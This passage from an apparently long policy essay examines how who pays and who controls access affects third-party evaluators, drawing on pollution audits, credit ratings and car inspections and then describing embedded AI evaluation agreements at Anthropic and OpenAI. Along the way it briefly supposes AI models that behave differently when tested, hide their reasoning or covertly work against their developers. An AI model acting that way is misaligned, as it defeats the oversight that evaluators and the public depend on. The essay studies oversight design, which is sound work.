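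In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested 139 professional auditors on five hypothetical cases with debatable accounting. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The gap was modest but statistically significant, although no fee was at stake. The auditors had recently left Arthur Andersen and had signed a consent form that mentioned bias, so they were probably on their guard. In follow-up experiments, participants who weren't auditors stayed biased even when they were paid for accurate private estimates, which suggests that they believed what they said.

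In the experiment, asking the auditors for their own valuation first made no significant difference to their answers. This casts some doubt on a 2006 recommendation by Moore and colleagues that auditors make their own assessments instead of just approving the client's. They reasoned that people are readier to accept someone else's biased proposal than to make one. Applied to AI, the recommendation would have an evaluator estimate a model's risk before reading the developer's estimate.

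Disclosing conflicts of interest, which AEF-1 relies on, may not help much either. Moore and colleagues cite research in which advisers became more willing to give biased advice once the recipient knew about the conflict, and recipients struggled to correct for the bias.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that there is only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality. Nelson, a critic, wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006), Bazerman and colleagues replied that doing nothing is riskier than reform.

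### Six clients instead of thousands

Frontier AI departs from these theories most obviously in having so few clients. Even an evaluator that worked for all six signatories of the White House accord would have only six clients to lose. A developer also might not drop an evaluator for being too gentle with a rival, and might even prefer a gentle evaluator. L is therefore large only if someone else, such as a regulator, an insurer or an accreditation body, would refuse the evaluator's future reports.

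A critical report could also lose the evaluator more than one client. Suppose a critical report about one developer makes each of the other five 10 percentage points less likely to hire the evaluator, and each developer's business is worth $6 million to the evaluator. The expected cost of reporting in the first example would rise from $2.4 million to $5.4 million.

An evaluator's risk of being caught understating a flaw depends on the flaw. Users quickly find ways around a public model's safeguards, so an evaluator who ignored an obvious weakness would soon look foolish. Users are much less likely to discover that an evaluator played down signs of sabotage in a model used only inside the company that developed it. Concern for reputation therefore gives the public the least protection in cases like this, where an outside check is most needed.

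| Assumption | Who relies on it | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have many clients | DeAngelo | No |
| Knowing a client makes later work cheaper | DeAngelo | Probably |
| Evaluators follow a disclosure rule they have committed to | Lizzeri | Only if a contract or law binds them |
| Buyers later learn the true quality | Strausz | Often for visible flaws, rarely for catastrophic risks |
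| There will be many future jobs | Strausz | Partly; there are few developers, but they release models often |
| Some readers take good reports at face value | Bolton and colleagues | Probably |
| Clients can hide bad reports | Bolton and colleagues | Often, though Illinois will require redacted audit reports from 2028 |

Requiring two evaluators, paying both upfront and publishing both reports looks better than the monopoly Strausz argues for. A single evaluator would have all six clients, and none of them could shop around. But nobody would catch what it missed, and if Lizzeri is right, it might publish little more than the fact that a model had passed. If two evaluators each independently missed a flaw 20% of the time, both would miss it only 4% of the time.

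Two evaluators per developer would still be hard to combine with rotation. If only four firms were qualified, a developer that changed its pair every five years would return to the original two after ten years, and both firms would know this when they wrote their first reports.

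## Evidence from other industries on who pays and who competes

Other industries have decades of audits, ratings and inspections, and in a few of them researchers have checked paid inspectors' reports against a second measurement. These checks provide evidence of how often evaluators give in to the companies that pay them, which we can't learn from theory.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and gives the regulator pollution readings from the plant's wastewater and air emissions. On paper, the rules are stricter than those in the Illinois AI law. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can ban auditors who file false reports. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm may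 not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

These rules did not produce honest audits. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the plants, the auditors and the regulator all agreed before the trial that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

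The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. The new system made four changes at once, so the trial measured their combined effect. The last column of the table gives the weaker evidence on each change.

| Part | How it worked | Evidence on its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Each plant had to use the auditor it was given | None |
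| Central payment | A common pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year | None for the pool itself; extra income alone does not explain the results |
| Re-testing | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced | Tentative; after a re-test, auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system |
| Accuracy bonus | In the second year, auditors earned 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the re-tests | Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began |

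Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but re-tests found that only 41% did. Auditors reported readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) for 73% of plants, compared with 19% in the re-tests. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came mostly from the incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the re-tests.

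Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depend on each other. If a central pool pays the auditors but plants choose them, plants can still shop for a lenient one. Re-testing without random assignment gives auditors only a weak reason to be honest, because a reputation for leniency still wins clients. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to cover the work. A levy that paid AI evaluators but let developers choose them would therefore copy only one part of the package, and that part probably would not work alone.

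The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so only those plants had much to fear from an honest audit. If this carries over to AI, more accurate audits will change developers' behaviour only where somebody acts on bad results. The White House accord includes no legal penalty, and the Illinois fines are small for the largest developers.

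Plants could also avoid being audited. In each year of the trial, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit, although they could be closed for it by law. Some had shut down or said they were exempt, but others took the risk, and the worst polluters may have been the most likely to do so. AI developers could stay out of a voluntary scheme much more easily.

The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the re-tests might have started to collude with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit frontier AI, where the first evaluation of a developer takes the most preparation.

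### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Credit ratings provide a natural experiment on the effect of who pays. Until the early 1970s, investors paid the agencies for ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change.

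When investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once issuers paid both, S&P's ratings rose and the gap disappeared. Safer bonds can't explain the rise, because the comparison covers the same bonds and Moody's ratings would have risen too.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. S&P might have been correcting ratings that were too harsh before 1974, but a general correction would probably have affected other bonds too. In a later study that Duflo and colleagues cite, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The gap between the ratings was larger when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

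Investors can also want inflated ratings. Financial rules often require an insurer or bank to hold more capital against a bond with a low rating, so an investor seeking high returns would like risky bonds to have high ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020), a draft paper, found that the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. A similar problem could arise if large customers paid for AI evaluations. A bank that had already decided to use a model, and needed a certificate to satisfy its regulator, would have little reason to hire a strict evaluator.

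The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having issuers pay for ratings. It concludes that issuer-paid ratings give a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ones. It notes that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

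This defence shows that the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order, but they could have done so while rating nearly all of them too highly. Suppose securities in the top grade are expected to default 1% of the time and those in the next grade 3% of the time, but the true rates are 10% and 30%. The order is still correct, but anyone who relied on the top grade would see ten times as many defaults as expected. A customer choosing between two AI models may need only a ranking, but a government deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how dangerous it is.

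### Factory audits in supply chains

Clothing brands and other large buyers often require their suppliers to pass audits of working conditions, which either the buyer or the supplier pays for. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid.

Factory auditing is closer to AI evaluation than taking a pollution reading is. A factory auditor inspects records, interviews staff and decides whether the findings count as a violation, much as an AI auditor might check whether a developer followed its own release policy. The study supports the idea that large customers should hire evaluators directly instead of asking developers for a certificate.

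But payers were not randomly assigned, and nobody re-inspected the factories to count the actual violations. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might run better factories or prepare more carefully for the visit. The result is therefore weaker evidence of bias than the Gujarat trial, despite its much larger sample.

Short and colleagues also found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, and that better-trained and more experienced teams reported more. Returning auditors may have grown too friendly with the managers, or the factories may have fixed their problems. If familiarity is the cause, an AI evaluation firm could rotate the staff assigned to each developer while keeping its knowledge of the developer's systems. This would cost less than making the developer change firms, although the firm would still want to keep the client.

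### Competition among rating agencies

Politicians have often called for more competition among rating agencies, hoping to make ratings more accurate. Becker and Milbourn tested this idea in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), using the growth of Fitch, the third-largest agency. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could check whether S&P and Moody's behaved differently where they faced more competition.

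S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Ratings shopping probably can't explain this result. S&P and Moody's publish ratings of almost all US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't suppress a bad rating by refusing to buy it. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the agencies' expected future profits, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations. Their explanation matches Strausz's theory of certification. If it is right, requiring developers to publish every report would stop them from hiding bad ones but would not remove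 all the harm from competition.

The causal claim is open to dispute because Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market shares alone, and by checking that companies' accounts had not become worse at predicting default where Fitch was strong. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the evidence and found that the result depended on the controls used for industry characteristics.

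Studies of how competition affects other ratings are mixed. Research on companies in many countries, summarised by HKUST (2023), found that global agencies gave more inflated ratings after losing market power. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also found that pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business.

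Competition sometimes improves assessments. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered a market that a single agency had served. They also cite evidence that competition improves stock analysts' forecasts. Investors pay these analysts indirectly, and the analysts' mistakes soon show because their predictions are short-term. Mistakes in bond ratings can take much longer to show, since a bond may not mature for ten or twenty years after an agency first rates it. Competition among AI evaluators would therefore probably work best where users can quickly find out which evaluator was wrong, such as in tests of how easily people can get around a public model's safeguards.

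### Competition among car inspectors

Most drivers want their car to pass its emissions test, and they bear little of the harm if it pollutes. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can compete by being lenient but not by charging less. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

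Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, this means that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed got through. The effect is small, and the study is more useful for what it shows about when competition makes garages lenient:

| Comparison | Effect of nearby competitors on pass rates |
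|---|---|
| Garages open to the public | Pass more cars |
| Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles | Do not pass more cars |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier, whose test is easier to manipulate | Clear increase |
| Cars from 2001 or later, whose test is harder to manipulate | Almost none |
| Garages in their first year of business | About four times the increase at established garages |

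The difference between older and newer cars is especially relevant to AI. Before a test, a mechanic can erase the fault codes from a car's computer, which then needs time on the road to rerun its checks. An older car may take the test with two of these checks incomplete, but a newer car with only one. This small reduction in the mechanic's discretion removed nearly all the effect of competition. AI evaluators have far more discretion, since they choose which attacks to try, how long to keep trying and when to call a result dangerous. Fixing some of these choices before the test starts could make evaluators less vulnerable to client pressure, even if the developer still pays.

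Nearly three-quarters of the new garages closed within two years, so they had little future business to lose and badly needed customers. Many AI evaluators are also new, and some may depend on winning their first few contracts, so they could behave as the new garages did.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) finds a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. In 13 markets, the government held tenders that brought in additional firms. The study used more than 15 million inspections of older cars to follow the same cars and firms before and after a competitor arrived. Overall pass rates at the existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Emissions pass rates rose from about 90% to 95%, so inspectors failed about half as many cars on emissions as before. Monitoring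 stations in these markets also recorded about 20% more air pollution.

Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new competitor opened, which suggests that the existing firms were building a reputation for easy passes. Pass rates rose most where a single firm had previously had no competitors, and each further competitor added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had many competitors. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competing firms, they also found almost no effect.

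They recommend giving each local market to a single firm chosen by public tender. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted only one US state that licensed a private monopoly, compared with 27 that used competing private firms and 11 that ran their own test centres.

If AI evaluators behave like Chilean car inspectors, limiting their number won't help much unless the limit is one. Connecticut may approve up to five private verifiers, and approving only two might let developers shop for a lenient one almost as easily. The Chilean result doesn't count against requiring two reports, though, because Chilean drivers choose one station and stations compete to be chosen. If two evaluators both had to test every model, neither would win work by being lenient.

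A tender for a single AI evaluator would also be harder to run than one for car inspections. The technology for inspecting cars is fairly standard, so the Chilean government can compare bids largely on price. If a government chose an AI evaluator the same way, it might pick the bidder that planned to do the least testing.

Competition can make inspectors lenient even when they are banned from selling other services. New York garages make money from repairs, so they have a reason beyond the test fee to please drivers. Swedish inspection stations are barred from selling repairs or anything else, yet their pass rates rose as they faced more competitors. For AI, this suggests that separating auditing from consulting is worthwhile but insufficient.

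### Public and private inspectors

State officials in California have rejected cars at more than twice the rate of private garages, according to research that Barahona and colleagues cite. Unlike garages, state inspectors don't need drivers to come back. But some of the difference could be because the two groups inspected different cars, and rejecting more cars is an improvement only if those cars deserved to fail.

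A US hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, can either pay a private organisation to accredit it or have a state agency inspect it. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) used the records of more than 4 million patients to compare patient outcomes at 3,337 accredited hospitals with those at 1,063 hospitals that state agencies inspected.

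| Outcome | Privately accredited | State inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, common medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, common operations | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, common medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, common operations | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

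The differences are small, and only those in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant. Private accreditation does not seem to have made hospitals noticeably worse or much better. But hospitals choose whether to be privately accredited, and the two groups may differ in size, location and patients. A hospital's death rate also depends far more on its staff and patients than on who inspected it, so a careless inspector could be hard to detect by comparing hospitals.

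In an older, direct check of inspectors, state agencies re-inspected 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission, the largest private accreditor, had approved. *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (US Government Accountability Office, 2004) reported that the agencies found serious deficiencies at 157 of the hospitals, and that the Joint Commission had found none of that kind at 123 of those 157. Conditions could have changed between the visits, and nobody checked how much the state agencies had missed. Still, the two methods give very different impressions of the same system. Governments that judge AI evaluators only by whether disasters follow could easily miss poor work that a second inspection would reveal.

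### Where paid private certification works

Electrical safety testing is probably the best example of a developer-pays model that works. Fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, when faulty wiring was a common cause of fires. Manufacturers now choose and pay UL or one of its competitors to test their products. US workplace rules require many electrical products to be approved by a laboratory that the government recognises and audits.

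A laboratory tests samples against a published standard, for example by checking whether a heater's casing gets too hot. Its inspectors then visit the factory to check that the products on sale match the samples. Anyone who doubts the result can buy the same heater and test it again.

It is hard to say how much safer this makes people, because building codes, lawsuits and better engineering have also reduced electrical accidents. Surveys by the testing industry's trade association have found dangerous faults more often in products that manufacturers certified themselves than in independently certified ones, but the association's members sell independent certification and have an interest in that result.

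The incentives are still much better than in frontier AI. A large laboratory has thousands of clients, so it can afford to lose one. A bad certificate can lead to a fire, a recall and a lawsuit, often within a few years. Retailers and building inspectors look for the laboratory's mark, so its reputation is worth a lot of money. The developer-pays model may therefore work better for routine certification of widely used AI products than for evaluating a few frontier developers for catastrophic risk, because routine certification has many clients and its failures are common enough to notice.

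Private evaluation can also matter without legal backing. In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most listed US railway bonds. The grades had no regulatory effect and mostly reflected public information. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return on it. Moody's income came from readers, not the railways. An AI evaluator that sold its reports to insurers and customers could have similar influence, but it would need far more private information than Moody did.

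Becker and Milbourn cite the suggestion that rating agencies began charging issuers instead of investors in the early 1970s partly because cheap photocopying let investors share ratings for free. A digital report on an AI model would be even easier to share.

### Checking a report with a second measurement

Re-testing worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. Some AI evaluations can be repeated in the same way. Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 standard attempts to get past a model's safeguards and reports that 2% succeed. If the developer has kept that exact version of the model, a second team can repeat the attempts. A result of 12% would be strong evidence that something was wrong with the first report, while 3% could easily be due to chance.

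A skilled tester who can try anything may find flaws that an honest but less skilled one misses. If a second team finds more flaws than the first, the first may have been lenient, hurried or less skilled. Regulators could still use the result to decide whom to hire, but they would need more evidence before accusing anyone of dishonesty.

Many of the most important AI findings are judgements, such as whether a model is likely to sabotage its developer's research, and a second team cannot check these by repeating a measurement. A bonus for accuracy could even do harm. In Gujarat, the easiest way for an auditor to match the re-test was to measure the pollution properly. But an AI evaluator whose pay depended on agreeing with a second team might guess what that team would say, and leave an unusual but correct concern out of the report.

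Repeating a test also doesn't help if the test itself is misleading. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. An honest laboratory could have repeated the standard test many times and got the same wrong answer. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road. An AI model that behaves differently when tested poses the same problem, so a second team should sometimes use different methods or study records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

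| Field | How someone can check a report | Closest equivalent in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Factory pollution | Measure the same outlet days later | Repeat a fixed set of attacks on a saved version of the model |
| Car emissions | Test the same car again, or measure it on the road | Repeat the test, or study the model in ordinary use |
| Bond ratings | Wait to see who defaults | Count incidents after release, if companies report them |
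| Factory working conditions | Send a second auditor | Have a second team review records and interview staff |
| Hospitals | Re-inspect, or compare patients' outcomes | Re-audit; there are too few catastrophes to compare |
| Electrical products | Buy and test another sample | Test the same saved version, if the developer allows access |

Researchers could try a version of the Gujarat trial on AI evaluators, but the sample of frontier models would be very small. If six developers each released eight models a year, the trial could randomly assign evaluators to 24 releases and let developers choose them for the other 24. Suppose evaluators chosen by developers gave a false all-clear to seven models, and randomly assigned evaluators gave one to a single model. This effect would be about as large as in Gujarat, but barely large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The researchers would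 also need a reliable way to find out which all-clears were false.

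## Access, scope and publication in current evaluation contracts

Anthropic and OpenAI now work with evaluators who accept no fee, but the companies still decide which models those evaluators can access and which evidence they may publish. Frontier developers therefore have more control over their evaluations than polluting plants in Gujarat had over their audits. The plants chose and paid their auditors, but the regulator could send a second team to measure emissions from the same chimney.

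Control over access, scope and publication can change what the public learns even if everyone is honest. Suppose a paid evaluator with deep access detects 80% of serious flaws and reports 70% of those, or 56% of all serious flaws. An unpaid evaluator with two weeks of ordinary access detects 40% and reports 95% of those, or 38%. If the developer then removed half of what the unpaid evaluator reported, the public would hear about only 19%. Judging the two by fees alone would favour the unpaid evaluator, even though the public would learn of more flaws from the paid one.

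### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto publication. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

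This could leave METR with a conclusion that nobody can check. For example, if METR found that a training method taught models to hide their reasoning, it could say so, but Anthropic might remove the description of the method as a trade secret.

Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Bank examiners work for a government that can penalise the bank, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The bad publicity from expelling METR is a real deterrent, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests while attracting much less attention.

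Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

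Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to help large organisations use Claude, Anthropic's model, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. Accenture could therefore lose consulting work if a report alarmed Claude's business customers, even if Anthropic never threatened to withhold a fee.

If Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year. That is about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, far below the 10% or 15% that worries auditors in other fields. But Faculty is much smaller than Accenture, and its managers could depend heavily on this one client. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially. Outsiders could better judge any such dependence if Accenture published Faculty's income from Anthropic and its own income from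 Claude-related consulting.

Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. It has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could help.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" to independent evaluators. The company announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will review some of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

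The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. The nonprofit Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

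Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations assessing OpenAI really seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

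Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The confirmation requirement protects readers from rumors, but employees may hesitate to raise serious concerns if OpenAI will learn about the conversation.

How much these limits matter depends on what is being evaluated. Transluce can learn a lot about the quality of a test without reading staff messages. But Apollo will assess a claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and the best evidence against it might come from an employee who noticed something odd. Von Arx argues that employees point out what evaluators are missing.

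Developers also influence findings by choosing what evaluators check. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. If the developer chooses the claims, an evaluator can confirm all of them without investigating a more worrying question. METR has more freedom in its OpenAI assessment because it will set its own priorities, but only within the agreed training run, so a problem that arose in a different run would fall outside its remit.

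Transluce has accepted a stricter limit on publication. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but has agreed not to publish any results about such models. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks arise during internal use, often long before release, so the unpublished results may be the most important ones. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

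In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. But he objected that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He relayed a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, though the prospect of another offer could still give it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

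The table compares these agreements with three other METR assessments described below. A dash marks an unclear term.

| Evaluator and developer | Payment | Access | Who sets the questions | Time | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | None | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | – | Ongoing | Can require redactions in set categories; no veto |
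| Accenture at Anthropic | Each side expects to invest $1 billion or more | Planned to be comparable to an employee's | – | Investment over five years | – |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo generally charges market rates | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Four agreed claims | Four months | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
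| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Inner workings of models | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | – | – |
| METR at OpenAI | None | Models and records from one training run | METR, within that run | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None; OpenAI covers computing | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Agreed topic; OpenAI decides on extra access | Six weeks | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
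| METR on Anthropic's research speed | None; free model use | Internal data and interviews | METR chose its methods | Eleven weeks | Could redact any non-public information |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 | None | Model, benchmark scores and one interview | – | Ten business days of model access | Could review and edit the summary |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Several versions of the model, with its written reasoning | – | – | Had to approve METR's post |

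### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

The most informative case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, since a company that automates its research could build dangerous models faster than anyone can test them. The team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held around fifteen interviews over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

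METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

METR also criticised what Anthropic had told the public. In August, the company had reported a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

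Anthropic had a safety threshold that depended on this sort of acceleration, so the wording mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could make this criticism only because Anthropic had shown it the private report. An evaluator that had no financial ties but had seen only the public version could not have noticed the difference.

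Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. METR could share its broadest conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and identify which findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

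Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge whether the hidden evidence supports a figure of 2 better than one of 1.3. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Parliament couldn't check that judgement either, because White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused a House of Commons committee's request for the unredacted report.

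Anthropic has some reason for secrecy, because rivals could copy its methods if the report explained how it had accelerated its research. That would be bad for the company and perhaps for safety too. But the same rule would let Anthropic hide embarrassing evidence that was also commercially sensitive, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had redacted a passage to protect its business or to avoid embarrassment. An agreed third party, such as a government institute, could read the redacted passages and report whether the stated reason was true.

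Redactions mattered less in some of METR's earlier work. Sato, a METR employee, wrote that OpenAI's redactions from the 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 covered details of its assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Deeper access may give evaluators more evidence that developers don't want to share, in which case the conclusions of the best-informed evaluators will often be the hardest to check.

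### Whether criticism costs an evaluator its access

METR's need for access could give it a reason to be lenient, but its record with Anthropic is mildly reassuring. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier risk report in which Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

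Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access than it expected for the autumn assessment, along with an embedded team. In this case, a critical report does not seem to have greatly raised METR's risk of losing the client. Anthropic may value METR partly because METR's criticism makes its approval more believable.

But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times. In May it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, to agree that the risk was very low. A company may tolerate criticism of its reasoning more easily than a finding that it should withdraw a profitable model, and METR has not yet given Anthropic such a finding.

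The November finding was not clearly bad for Anthropic either. Faster research may worry regulators, but it could also impress investors and customers. The finding also supports the case for slowing the industry down, which Anthropic's chief executive had made publicly in September. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. A finding that hurt the developer's sales and that the developer strongly disputed would be a better test.

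### Short tests before release

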